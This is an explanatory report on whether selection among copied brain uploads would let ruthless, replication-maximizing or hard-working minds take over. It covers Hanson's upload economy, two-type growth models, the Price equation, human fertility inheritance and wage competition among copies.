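# Selection among copied uploads: would ruthless or replication-maximizing minds take over?

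## Uploads, copying and the argument from selection

An upload is a human mind run as software from a detailed scan of a brain. No uploads exist. Since the 1990s a few economists and philosophers have asked what would happen to a society that had them, and much of their writing focuses on the fact that software can be copied. If some uploads multiply more readily than others, their copies may come to make up most of the population. The most common values could then differ greatly from those of the people who were originally scanned, even if no individual upload changed its values. Writers disagree about whether this would favor minds that harm others, minds that want as many copies as possible, or minds that work hard and cooperate.

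### What an upload is and what copying makes possible

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) described how someone might make an upload without understanding how brains think. Researchers would learn how small units of the brain behave, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. They would then take a brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and rebuild the network in a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough, the whole should respond to inputs as the original brain would. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works.

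An upload therefore differs from an imitation of a person. The survey *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the internal causes of behavior, and "simulation" for one that only matches the outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. The "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford University announced in November 2026 is not an upload either. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team will train a model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, and this kind of imaging cannot pick out single neurons.

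Three more terms recur in the debate. A founder is a person whose brain supplied the scan. A lineage is all the copies descended from one founder; Hanson calls it a clan. A saved state is a stored snapshot of an upload that its holder can use to start new copies.

Copying an upload produces two identical minds, which then diverge as their experiences differ. The copy is already a skilled adult, so nobody has to raise or educate it. Hanson argued that the limits on reproduction therefore become economic and political, depending on who will pay for the hardware and who will try to stop the copying. An upload that loses its hardware can restart from its last saved snapshot, and an employer can start a thousand workers from one snapshot taken on a good morning. But a thief could also turn one stolen snapshot into millions of captive copies. Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em* (2016), estimated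 that uploads could afford to save themselves at least every five minutes of subjective time.

Uploads can also run at different speeds. Hanson expects the cost of running an upload to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. He takes a thousand times human speed as typical, which would let an upload experience a century in about five weeks.

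Science is still a long way from any of this. Zanichelli and colleagues report that complete wiring maps exist only for small animals and that the largest densely mapped piece of a mouse brain is one cubic millimeter. They also report that nobody has recorded the activity of more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution, even in a worm. The latest milestone, in September 2026, was a map of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* puts it at 166,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. After enthusiasts posted videos of the mapped fly playing computer games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* why "we have not uploaded flies". The map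 gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, offers the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation, with an error of 20 to 50 years. Even that emulation would be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, not a copy of a particular person.

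### The argument in five premises

The argument from selection, the change in a population's make-up that comes about because some types multiply or last more than others, runs as follows:

1. Uploads differ in their dispositions, as their founders did.
2. A copy begins with every disposition of the upload it comes from.
3. Some dispositions raise the rate at which copies of an upload appear and stay running.
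4. Copying is fast compared with the rate at which laws, technology and circumstances change.
5. Nothing stops it: no law, agreement or authority holds back the types that copy fastest.

The population's values therefore shift from those of the founders as a group toward those of the few founders whose dispositions favored copying.

The conclusion is about which way values would change and leaves open whether the new values would be worse. It holds even if most uploads refuse on principle to be copied, because their share of the population would then shrink.

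Uploads differ from ordinary people most in how they inherit values. A copy starts with all of its original's values, whereas children resemble their parents loosely and pick up many of their values elsewhere. Hanson concluded that ideas spreading from outside the lineage would therefore have less room to alter the result of selection among uploads. The premise that uploads differ from one another is also safe as long as the founders are an ordinary mix of people, but whoever chooses the founders could narrow the mix and leave less variation for selection to act on.

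Hanson supported the premise about speed by comparing uploads with human families. The Hutterites, a religious group in the United States, averaged nine children per family for a century, and a minority growing that fast could in principle come to dominate a country. But a few centuries contain only about a dozen human generations, and the world changes too much in that time for the process to finish. An upload population could grow as fast as factories made hardware, provided that someone paid.

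Most of the dispute is about the other two premises. The claim that some dispositions raise the rate of copying is nearly empty until someone specifies which dispositions, and by how much. The claim that nothing stops the process is about politics. Hanson expected demands to ban uploading or restrict copying, but he thought a ban would only cause a delay without a world government or strong agreements between states. Even a world government, he thought, might miss copying done in secret. A reader who thinks such agreements are feasible can accept the other premises and still reject the conclusion.

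### Three dispositions that are easy to confuse

Discussions of the subject often conflate three traits. The first is readiness to multiply. In its extreme form, this trait makes a mind replication-maximizing, or disposed to turn resources into as many lasting copies of itself as possible, whatever else it gives up. The second is readiness to work without limit. This report calls such a mind "industrious" if it will work long and hard for little and has no wish to harm anyone. The third is readiness to seize resources. A ruthless mind has this trait and will harm, deceive or rob others whenever that benefits it.

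Three uploaded contract lawyers could differ in how much they want to be copied, how hard they work and how honest they are. Ada loves the company of her copies and spends all her savings on making more, but every Ada works short hours and repays what she borrows. Boris works every waking hour for only enough pay to cover his upkeep, and has never agreed to be copied. Clara has no copies and wants none, works as little as she can, and empties her clients' accounts when she expects to get away with it.

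None of the three lawyers is certain to take over. Whether a disposition spreads depends on its fitness, here meaning how fast a type's copies increase relative to others. Ada's money runs out. Hanson expected uploads who copy themselves wildly to become more numerous at first, then to fall behind those who copy only when it pays, in both numbers and wealth. Boris would be a bargain for any employer, but there is only one of him. Clara's prospects depend on how much there is to steal and how well other people guard it.

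Hanson expected selection to favor capable people who accept copying and will work for low wages. His forecast does not include ruthlessness, but ruthlessness could still spread by accident, because copying passes on whole minds, without the shuffling of traits that lets a useful one spread separately under sexual reproduction. A lineage that spreads because its founder was a superb and inexpensive programmer also spreads that founder's temper, politics and honesty. If a few dozen founders supply most of the population, these incidental traits could matter as much as the ones employers were paying for.

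### Selection and value drift within a mind

A population's values can also change because its members change. Value drift within a mind is a change in one upload's values through experience, aging or editing. The difference is easy to state in symbols. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of the population that belongs to lineage *i*, and *v*ᵢ the average strength with which its members hold some value. The average for the whole population is then

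*V* = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ.

Selection between lineages changes the shares *p*. Drift changes the strengths *v*.

Suppose that 90 of 100 uploads value their leisure highly and ten do not. If each of the ten makes nine copies, the leisure-lovers fall from 90 percent of the population to 47 percent, though each still values leisure as much as before. Now suppose instead that nobody makes a copy, but half of the 90 stop valuing leisure highly after decades of work. The leisure-lovers then make up 45 percent. A census would show almost the same result in both cases, but comparing each upload with its own earlier snapshot would distinguish selection from drift, because only drift changes the values of individual uploads.

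Drift need not be for the worse. Hanson expects older uploads to lie less, commit fewer crimes and prefer peace to excitement, as older people do. He also expects minds to grow so inflexible within a few centuries of experience that they must retire. In the 1994 article he warned that someone might edit an upload's values by trying the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, again and again from the same starting point until the values came out as desired. He did not recommend this, and he thought ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

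Selection and drift also reinforce each other. Exact copying adds no new variety, so selection alone can only pick among the founders. Hanson argued that once the most extreme founders prevail, values can evolve further only as fast as they drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. Drift supplies new variants, and anyone who holds the saved states can multiply the useful ones and restart the rest from an earlier point. A technique that permanently froze every upload's values would therefore end drift but not the kind of selection in the leisure example.

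### The literature and the assumption behind it

Hanson's 1994 article set out the core of the argument and forecast that Darwinian evolution would again become a powerful force in human history. In *The future of human evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom described longer-term scenarios in which evolution goes on producing complex and intelligent organization while gradually eliminating every form of being that people care about. Without predicting this outcome, he argued that if evolution leads there by default, the only escape is a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) turned from single uploads to groups of related copies whose members would accept deletion for the group's aims. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) worked out an economy of uploads, which he calls "ems", and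 presented it as strange but on the whole good for those who live in it. Bayesian Investor's *Ems Evolve* (2017) noted that the book prompted worries much like Bostrom's.

These works all assume that uploads will matter economically before cheaper artificial minds do, though some depend on this assumption more than others. Hanson stated it in 1994 under the heading "If A.I. Is Hard". He expected computers to match the brain's raw power well before anyone could program human-level intelligence into them, so copying a brain would be the shortcut. He based this on his impression from nine years in AI research and acknowledged that many colleagues disagreed. The 2016 book assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability when uploads arrive. Bostrom's argument depends on the assumption least because it covers future intelligent life of any kind.

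In late 2026, the assumption that uploads will come first looks wrong. AI systems not based on brain scans already do a good deal of paid work, while nobody has emulated a fly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, predicts artificial general intelligence within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and considers human uploads unlikely to come first. Funding also favours AI, which receives hundreds of billions of dollars a year, compared with low tens of millions for emulation. Uploads might still follow soon afterwards. The memo estimates that even superintelligent researchers would need about a year, and at least six months, because fixing, slicing and imaging tissue takes time however intelligent the researchers are.

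The argument would change if uploads arrived after human-level AI. In Hanson's scenario, a copy borrows money to buy its hardware and repays the loan from its wages. The memo estimates that an early upload running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of the graphics chips used for AI. On its middle figure of 20,000, all the chips forecast to exist at the end of 2026 would support about 2,000 uploads. Chips will get cheaper, but for artificial minds as well as uploads. A lender has no reason to finance a copy if other software does the same job for less. Hanson wrote in 1994 that human-level AI at competitive hardware costs would end the upload era, and that many of his conclusions might then no longer apply.

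If the order changed, uploads would still differ from one another, and copies would still inherit their traits exactly. But the demand for cheap upload labor would disappear, and that demand is the main reason to expect industrious lineages to spread. Copies would then multiply mostly where someone wanted them for their own sake and could already afford them, which favors rich founders who like the idea of having many copies of themselves.

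## How a rare type of copy comes to dominate

Selection needs variation, inheritance and unequal copying. Exact copying takes care of inheritance among uploads, but variation among them would have an unusual source.

In plants and animals, new variation begins with random errors in copying DNA. Bostrom pointed out that uploads could avoid almost all such errors, because whoever makes a copy can check several times that it matches the original before running it. But the people originally uploaded would still differ from one another, and he thought those differences were enough for selection to act on. He assumed that some people alive today would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure to get ahead.

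New differences also appear after copying. Bostrom mentioned ordinary growth, outside ideas, enhancement, and swapping mental modules between uploads, which could have combined effects that nobody predicted. Hanson expected copies to make themselves different on purpose. He wrote that identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart, so a member of a million-copy lineage should try even harder to be different. Shulman described one way to prevent this, in which copies agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values have diverged much.

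Founders would surely differ in how readily they multiply. We can calculate how large a difference a rare type would need to become dominant, and how long that would take.

### Two types that copy at different rates

Suppose a population starts with *X*₀ uploads of a fast-copying type and *Y*₀ of a slow-copying type. If they grow exponentially at rates *a* and *b*, then after time *t* their numbers are

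*X* = *X*₀e^(*at*) and *Y* = *Y*₀e^(*bt*).

Dividing one by the other gives the odds that an upload picked at random belongs to the fast type, and taking logarithms turns the result into a straight line:

ln(*X*/*Y*) = ln(*X*₀/*Y*₀) + (*a* − *b*)*t*.

If *p* is the fast type's share of the population, the left side equals ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the log odds. It rises at a constant speed equal to the difference between the growth rates. Biologists use the same formula in the laboratory, and *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* derives it for two lines of cancer cells that grow without affecting each other.

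Now suppose the fast type doubles every month and the slow type every two months. In two months the fast type quadruples while the slow type doubles, so the fast type's odds double. To go from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent, those odds must rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. This takes a little over 13 doublings of the odds, or about 27 months. A type that starts at one in a million needs between 26 and 27 doublings to reach 99 percent, or about 53 months.

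| Months elapsed | Share if the fast type starts at 1% | Share if it starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 12 | 39% | 0.006% |
| 24 | 98% | 0.4% |
| 36 | over 99.9% | 21% |
| 48 | over 99.9% | 94% |

The fast type's initial rarity does little to protect the other types. Starting 10,000 times rarer only doubles the time it takes to dominate. The fast type would also be easy to overlook, since after two years it would still make up less than half a percent of the population.

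The size of the advantage matters much more. If the slow type's growth rate were only 3 percent lower than the fast type's, the fast type would take about 37 years to grow from 1 to 99 percent of the population. The pace of copying matters too. Bostrom thought an upload population might double in days or less. If the fast type doubled every day and the slow type every two days, the same rise would take 27 days instead of 27 months.

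The fast type can come to dominate without the slow type dying out. During those 27 months the slow type's numbers grow almost 10,000-fold, even as its share falls from 99 percent to 1 percent. Bostrom distinguished this kind of defeat, in which the losers survive as a shrinking share of the population, from extinction.

### Separating selection from drift

Real populations contain many types, and their members change over time. The Price equation, which George Price published around 1970, accounts for both. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives it from definitions alone. As before, *p*ᵢ is the population share of lineage *i*, *v*ᵢ is the average strength of some value within it, and *V* is the average for the whole population. The lineage's relative fitness in numbers of copies, *w*ᵢ, is its share at the end of a period divided by its share at the start, and Δ*v*ᵢ is the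 change in *v*ᵢ over that period.

The average at the end of the period is the sum of *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ + Δ*v*ᵢ) over all lineages. Subtracting the average at the start leaves two sums, one of *p*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − 1)*v*ᵢ and one of *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢΔ*v*ᵢ. Because relative fitness always averages 1, the first sum is the covariance between fitness and the value, a measure of how far the two go together. Therefore

Δ*V* = Cov(*w*, *v*) + E(*w*Δ*v*),

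where E stands for the average across the population. In words, the change in a population's average value equals the tendency of lineages with that value to multiply faster, plus the average change within lineages, with fast-growing lineages counting for more. The covariance is selection. For uploads, the other term is value drift within minds.

Suppose 80 of 100 uploads love leisure and 20 do not. Each of the 20 makes three copies, so there are now 80 of each kind, and the leisure-lovers' share has fallen from 80 to 50 percent. Then a tenth of the leisure-lovers stop loving leisure, which leaves 72 out of 160, or 45 percent. Selection accounts for 30 points of the fall and drift for five. If a tenth of the fast copiers had come to love leisure instead, drift would have raised the share by five points, even though the fast copiers began as only a fifth of the population.

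Gardner stressed that the equation is an identity and yields no predictions without further assumptions. He reported that some critics liken it to the footballer's stock answer that a team wins by scoring more goals. He replied that someone who does not yet know the aim of the game needs exactly that answer.

The covariance in the equation equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness on the trait, so selection stops if every lineage has the same values, however fast they all multiply. It also stops if the trait makes no difference to relative fitness. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of a gene that leads its bearer to save the whole species. The gene does not spread, because every other gene benefits equally. An upload that invented cheaper hardware and gave it away would likewise help all lineages to grow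 without raising its own share.

### Selection for wanting children

Humans offer a partial test, since some people want more children than others and pass on part of that difference. Hanson's example was the Hutterites, with nine children per family. They numbered about 58,000 in 2024, or seven in every million people. If every Hutterite child survived and stayed, and every couple raised nine children, while everyone else only replaced themselves, then under the two-type model the Hutterites would be half of humanity in about eight generations, or 240 years.

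Those conditions are far from realistic, as the evidence on inheritance shows. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) gathered estimates of how much of the variation in family size is genetic. In modern low-fertility societies the figure is usually between 20 and 40 percent. One American study found that genes account for 24 to 76 percent of the variation in desired, ideal and expected family size. In societies that had not yet moved to small families, the genetic share was close to zero, which suggests that inherited differences began to affect family size once people had choice and contraception.

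Collins and Page then added inheritance to the United Nations' population model. Large families supply more of the children, so the average child comes from a larger family than the average woman has. In their model the difference is one child. With 30 percent heritability, average family size therefore rises by about 0.3 children per 30-year generation once a country has completed its shift to small families. Their median projection for 2095–2100 was 2.21 children per woman worldwide, compared with 1.82 without inheritance. If children matched their parents exactly, as copies of uploads do, average family size would rise by one child per generation under the same equation.

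Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, showed how imperfect inheritance can stop this process. If women of a high-fertility type have 1.2 daughters on average, and 80 percent of those daughters keep the type, each woman leaves an average of 0.96 high-fertility daughters. If the other women average a third of a daughter each, the population shrinks even when a quarter of their daughters switch to the high-fertility type. Arenberg and colleagues also found that large families are getting smaller, with fertility falling in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries and in all 16 of the groups into which they divided Indian women.

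In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Hanson also doubted that selection was about to reverse our decline, since it had not visibly reversed the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome. One of the two researchers who made the 2018 projection replied that anyone who expects a permanent decline must explain how culture can keep offsetting the accumulating effect of selection.

Much of this dispute is about whether populations will grow, but selection does not require growth. Arenberg and colleagues noted that high-fertility types could come to make up the whole population even if they had too few children to replace themselves. The human evidence supports the direction of the effect in the argument about uploads, but it also shows how easily weak inheritance and cultural change can swamp that effect.

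Most of what limits selection in humans would not apply to uploads, because their copies are exact and need no childhood. Drift could still shrink a fast-copying type, but only if members lost the type's disposition quickly. If the type doubled every month, more than half its members would have to lose the disposition each month for its numbers to fall.

### Sorting existing types and evolving new ones

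Yudkowsky's essay disputes the claim that selection is as inescapable as gravity wherever competitors with limited resources can pass on their characteristics. He objected that this ignores how much selection there is. He calculated that a gene with a 3 percent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population. The two-type model gives the same figure for a gene that starts in one of 100,000 individuals and ends in all but one.

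He listed what evolution needs to build complex new features. Things must replicate, and they must differ substantially in both their characteristics and how much they reproduce. Those characteristics must stay correlated with reproduction and pass faithfully down many generations. New arrivals must make up a large part of the population, and all of this must hold through many rounds. Corporations don't meet these conditions because a spin-off barely resembles its parent. Self-copying nanomachines have the opposite problem if their builders encrypt the instructions so that one wrong bit scrambles everything, because almost no variation then arises for selection to act on. They would also run out of raw material after a few generations.

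Like the nanomachines, uploads would be copied faithfully, and they might also go through few generations. But they would start with all the variety of their human founders, and selecting among existing variants is much faster than building something new. Yudkowsky measured generations by the fraction of a population that is newly created. By that measure, the fast type in the monthly example rises from 1 to 99 percent in about 14 generations, because its advantage is so large.

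A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made a similar point about nanomachines that copy themselves until a built-in circuit breaker stops them. A single machine whose descendants lack a working breaker could start runaway growth, which takes one step of selection and no new complexity.

Sorting can fill the world with copies of an unusually hard-working or dishonest person, but it cannot produce a kind of mind that no founder had. Picking one founder out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, and picking one out of everyone alive takes 33. By contrast, Yudkowsky credited biological evolution with thousands of bits.

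In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicted that "with sufficient further evolution" our descendants will probably know plainly that they value having more descendants, whereas humans have only a mix of desires that used to produce them. Yudkowsky's doubts apply fully to this prediction if no founder has a replication-maximizing mind, but hardly at all if one founder already comes close.

Editing could also make up for the lack of generations. Yudkowsky observed that people design the complex changes in corporations, and that bankruptcy adds only a little selection afterward. Anyone able to edit uploads could likewise design new dispositions and let competition select among them.

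### Scarce hardware and separate niches

The two-type model assumes that only a type's own copying rate limits its growth, which cannot remain true as the population grows. If the monthly example starts with 10,000 uploads, it ends 27 months later with almost 10 billion. The version that starts with one fast copier among a million ends with about 10 quadrillion. Hardware would run short long before populations reached these sizes, and the shortage would slow both sorting and the evolution of anything new.

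How much the rise of fast copiers slows depends on whether uploads give up their machines. Suppose uploads keep the machines they have, and each fast copier still obtains new ones at twice the rate of each slow copier. The rise from 1 to 99 percent then takes almost 20 doublings of the total stock of machines. If the stock doubles once a year, that is almost 20 years instead of 27 months. If the stock stops growing and uploads keep their machines, the shares stop changing. If the stock is fixed but a tenth of the machines fall vacant each month, the rise takes about eleven and a half years.

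Scarcity can also change which type wins. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* explains that an advantage can remain constant in a crowded population only if the type that grows faster at first can also sustain larger numbers. Uploads as eager to multiply as Ada, the lawyer with many copies, might not meet that condition, because when every machine is taken, willingness to be copied matters less than the ability to pay for hardware.

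A type's advantage can change as the type becomes common. If the advantage falls to zero when the type reaches 70 percent of the population, the log odds stop rising and the types coexist. Hanson gave a reason to expect this in some trades. Copies of one person think alike, which could put a large lineage at a disadvantage in creative work. In contract law, by contrast, a large supply of standardized workers might help a lineage build its reputation. One lineage could then supply most of the lawyers without displacing the novelists. But selection would continue within each trade, and novelists who readily copied themselves could still displace equally good novelists who did not.

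## Willingness to be copied and to work for little

The two-type model does not specify what kind of people would copy themselves quickly. Hanson reached his forecast of able, cheap and willing workers by asking what an upload would want before letting a copy of herself start work.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care either way whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original will keep her job, spouse and belongings, and the copy will start with nothing. Hanson thought she might agree if she expected the copy's life to be worth living, which for her means that the copy earns enough for some minimum standard of living.

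If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can repay a loan for its hardware and still have a life worth living. The lawyer may enjoy her copies' company but dislike their competition, and these feelings lower or raise her threshold, the lowest wage at which she would let a copy start. While lawyers earn more than that, she keeps making copies, and so do her copies, who have the same threshold. As more lawyers compete for work, the wage falls to the threshold.

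Suppose it costs 10 a month to run an upload, including loan repayments, energy and upkeep. The subsistence wage is then 10, just enough to cover that cost. There are three contract lawyers, Dora, Emil and Flora, who each earn 100. Each has a threshold, which includes the 10 for running costs, and leaves the trade along with any copies once pay drops below it. Dora's threshold is 60, Emil's is 30 and Flora's is 12. Suppose also that clients spend 300 a month on contract law whatever the price, so they hire more lawyers as lawyers get cheaper.

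| Monthly wage | Lawyers hired | Who accepts this wage | Left for each lawyer after hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | Dora, Emil, Flora | 90 |
| 60 | 5 | Dora, Emil, Flora | 50 |
| 30 | 10 | Emil, Flora | 20 |
| 12 | 25 | Flora | 2 |

The trade ends up with eight times as many lawyers, all of them Flora or her copies, and Dora and Emil have lost their jobs. Hardware used to take 30 of the 300 that clients spend and now takes 250. Flora would have accepted 12 even at the start, when she was earning 100 like the others, so nobody's standards have changed. Dora and Emil need not be poor. Hanson thought that people who stayed out of the competition could live well on investments, though they would be a shrinking share of the population.

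### Why a few willing founders are enough

Employers can fill every opening with copies of one upload who will work for 12. In an ordinary labor market, a person who will work for 12 fills only one job, and employers must pay more to fill the rest. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), a mostly admiring review of *The Age of Em*, gives the example of a company with a thousand openings for programmers, which can find one brilliant and hard-working programmer and copy her a thousand times.

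But a single willing founder might not push the wage all the way down. Flora's 25 copies have a total of 50 a month left after paying for hardware. If they kept their number to ten and charged just under 30 each, they would have almost 200, and Emil would still be out of work. Hanson's argument therefore requires "a few" such uploads, by which he meant enough that they cannot conspire to keep wages high. A rival founder with a threshold of 12 would be enough to prevent this, as would a few copies of Flora who undercut the others.

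In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson divided the wage for any type of job into three parts:

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + the extra pay that brings a second able upload into competition.

The training cost per copy falls quickly as the number of copies grows. Training that costs 100,000 adds 100 to the cost of each of 1,000 copies, but only 0.10 to the cost of each of a million. This would also let willing uploads enter trades that none of them knows, because a lender can profit by paying for the training if the going wage exceeds an upload's threshold by more than its share of the training cost. Hanson expected programmers to face this competition before janitors, because early uploads would lack good bodies.

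These wages are payments for a given amount of work. If Emil drafts three contracts in the time Flora takes to draft one, he can charge 10 for work that she will not do for less than 12. A more able upload can therefore underbid one that would accept less per hour, so the lineage that wins a trade need not be the one with the lowest standards.

Latecomers might not be able to underbid the first uploads. Hanson expected the first few to have more experience, lower costs and a proven record if scanning a brain costs far more than copying an upload, or if hardware is so cheap that even the first uploads run very fast. Billions of copies of a few dozen people might then fill almost every kind of job. He thought that delaying uploads would increase this advantage, because cheaper hardware would let the first uploads run faster. But a head start also protects early founders from people who would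 accept less, and the most willing of a few dozen people may not be very willing. In *The Age of Em*, the first founders are people at the peak of their careers, while later ones are young and learn more easily, so they might eventually overtake the early founders.

### The labor market in The Age of Em

In the 2016 book, Hanson assumed that copies of 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and that 1,000 useful "tweaks", or small adjustments to an upload's mind, are available. He estimated that by then almost all wages will have fallen to about four times the cost of hardware and utilities or less. For the lawyers, that means a wage of 40 or less, which Emil might accept and Dora would not. In his scenario, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive lineages, and uploads work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day.

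The estimates assume competitive markets and little regulation. Hanson told io9 that he chose low regulation partly because it is easier to analyze, and that many places would eventually regulate many things. His book also assumes, in a passage Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib, that enough uploads are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and that uploads have not organized to avoid competing. Hanson chose some of the book's values because they seemed likely and others because they were simple, so the figures in the thousands are best read as orders of magnitude.

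The same passage predicts that most of the extra pay for being clever or healthy would disappear, because employers could have as many copies of a clever person as they liked. Lawyers would then cost little more than janitors, so employers who now limit how many lawyers they hire because of the expense would hire more.

The best lineage at a job would keep a small premium. Hanson estimated what it might be in *Boost For Being Best*, a draft passage for the paperback edition that he posted on his blog, Overcoming Bias. If founders come from 10 billion people, and productivity varies among them as wages do today, the best person at a job is a little over 3 percent more productive than the second best. The best lineage could take that advantage as 20 minutes of extra leisure a day in a 70-hour week. If lineages' incomes differed as much as the fortunes of today's richest people do, it could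 take about an hour a day.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias doubted that even this would last. The commenter argued that any copy facing deletion will accept one cent less than its fellows, so a single defector can bring the wage down to the cost of hardware. Hanson answered that a lineage pays for its members' training and marketing in return for a share of their wages, under contracts that forbid them to undercut it. Lineages without such contracts go bankrupt because they never recover what they spend on training. This explains why the surviving lineages would need the contracts, but not how a lineage punishes a copy that had nothing to lose, and the commenter reasonably pressed the point. Founders with high thresholds lose in either case, so the dispute matters more to the uploads' comfort than to the direction of selection.

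### Copies made for a single task

In *The Age of Em*, copies that Hanson calls "spurs" do most of the work. A spur starts at the beginning of a working day and retires or stops running by the end of it.

The reason is that spurs cost less to run. An upload that works eight hours and rests for 16 needs hardware for all 24, while a copy that works eight hours and then ends does the same work with a third of the hardware time. With a 12-hour working day, the cost falls by half, which fits the book's estimate that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. But the employer loses whatever the spur learned.

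Spurs therefore suit work that doesn't need to be remembered. Slate Star Codex describes a hospital that saves a surgeon's state on the morning after a good night's sleep. When a copy gets tired, it finishes its current operation, and the hospital deletes it and starts another from the saved state. In another of the review's examples, one upload takes a holiday every day and a thousand copies of it go to work every morning, each remembering a life of almost constant holidays. The book uses human fatigue to estimate how long a spur would last. People lose about 0.1 percent of their mental performance per minute of work and recover 1 percent per minute of rest, so they need breaks for about a tenth of the day, no more than an hour or two apart. Hanson concluded that many spurs would last about an hour.

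Spurs also change which founder is cheapest. Suppose Flora works eight hours a day and refuses to make spurs. A rival who also wants 2 a month beyond the cost of hardware, but accepts spurs, could do Flora's work for less than 6. So a founder's attitude to her copies being ended could matter as much as her attitude to pay. Hanson compared the end of a short-lived copy to being too drunk at a party to remember it later, and expected selection to favor people who see it that way. Someone who sees it as death would have to charge two or three times as much for most kinds of work. Because running an upload very slowly costs very little, Hanson thought employers could often afford to retire a spur to a slow life of leisure instead of ending it.

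### Why reckless copiers fall behind

Eagerness to copy helps a lineage only up to a point, because someone must pay for every copy's hardware. Two lineages might each have savings of 1,000 and enough work for 50 copies. Each copy costs 10 a month to run, and a copy with a job earns 12 a month. The cautious lineage runs 50 copies and saves 100 a month. The other lineage runs 100 copies because its members like having one another around, so it earns 600 a month and spends 1,000. After two and a half months its savings are gone, and it has to shut down the 50 copies without jobs. Both lineages now have 50 copies, but the cautious one also has 1,250 to spend on hardware when new jobs open up.

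Hanson argued that, over many rounds of copying, selection favors the lineage with the highest long-term return on its wealth. New copies, new skills and rest all count as investments. A lineage that is too reluctant to copy itself also loses, because it leaves profitable jobs to others. The winners keep any comfort that pays for itself in better work and give up only the "frills" that do not, so they do not become as poor as possible. They would also have to handle risk as long-term investors do. A lineage that repeatedly staked all its wealth on a 60 percent chance of doubling it would gain 20 percent per bet on average, but its chance of surviving ten such bets would be 0.6 percent.

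This argument counts against impatient copiers more than against replication-maximizing minds in general. A mind that wanted as many lasting copies as possible would work, save and invest first, and for a long time its finances would look exactly like those of a lineage that only wanted to be rich. The argument also depends on copiers paying for their own copies. If a government gave every new upload more than 10 a month, copies without jobs would turn a profit, and the reckless lineage would pull ahead.

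### Bottlenecks, customers and unusual workers

Hanson expects an upload economy to double in size about once a month, partly because he estimates that today's factories could reproduce their own equipment in one to three months. In Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan called this the book's "single craziest claim". He wrote that hundreds of bottlenecks, such as natural resources, location and regulation, slow real growth, and that something as simple as zoning might be enough to hold it back. He added that if uploads were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at their usual speed. He would be amazed if uploads even doubled the world's growth rate, and in Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* he wrote that the world economy will never double in a single year.

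Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have said the same before farming or industry began. Obstacles delayed both, but people overcame them, and a city or nation that might dominate the world by removing its obstacles would have a strong reason to do so. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, growth rates jumped more than fiftyfold each time. Caplan answered that doubling the economy every month means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", and that larger and faster changes run into more of them. Caplan has the better case on speed, because farming and industry took generations to spread and so provide little evidence about whether mines, power grids and planning offices could keep up with that pace.

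Wages could fall even without such speed. Suppose hardware is so scarce that only ten uploads can work as contract lawyers. Clients still spend 300, so each lawyer earns 30 instead of 12. But Flora's copies need only 2 a month beyond the cost of hardware, so they will bid up to 28 to rent a machine. Emil needs 20 to live on and can bid only 10. Flora's copies get the machines, the machines' owners get the extra income, and Emil is no better off than before. Scarce land or energy would have the same effect by raising the price of hardware. Scarcity helps only uploads who already own their machines. Unlike a shortage of machines, a legal limit on the number of copies could protect wages if it reserved some jobs for Emil and Dora.

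Another objection is that copies are customers as well as workers, so wages need not fall as their numbers grow. The population of the United States has grown enormously over two centuries, and wages have risen. In the 1994 article, Hanson attributed the general rise in wealth per person to economies growing faster than populations, and noted that uploads could reverse this. If clients doubled their spending on contract law to 600, the wage would rise for a while, but more Floras would start work until 50 were employed and the wage was back at 12. Higher demand would give uploads lasting gains only if it kept growing faster than factories could build hardware for new copies.

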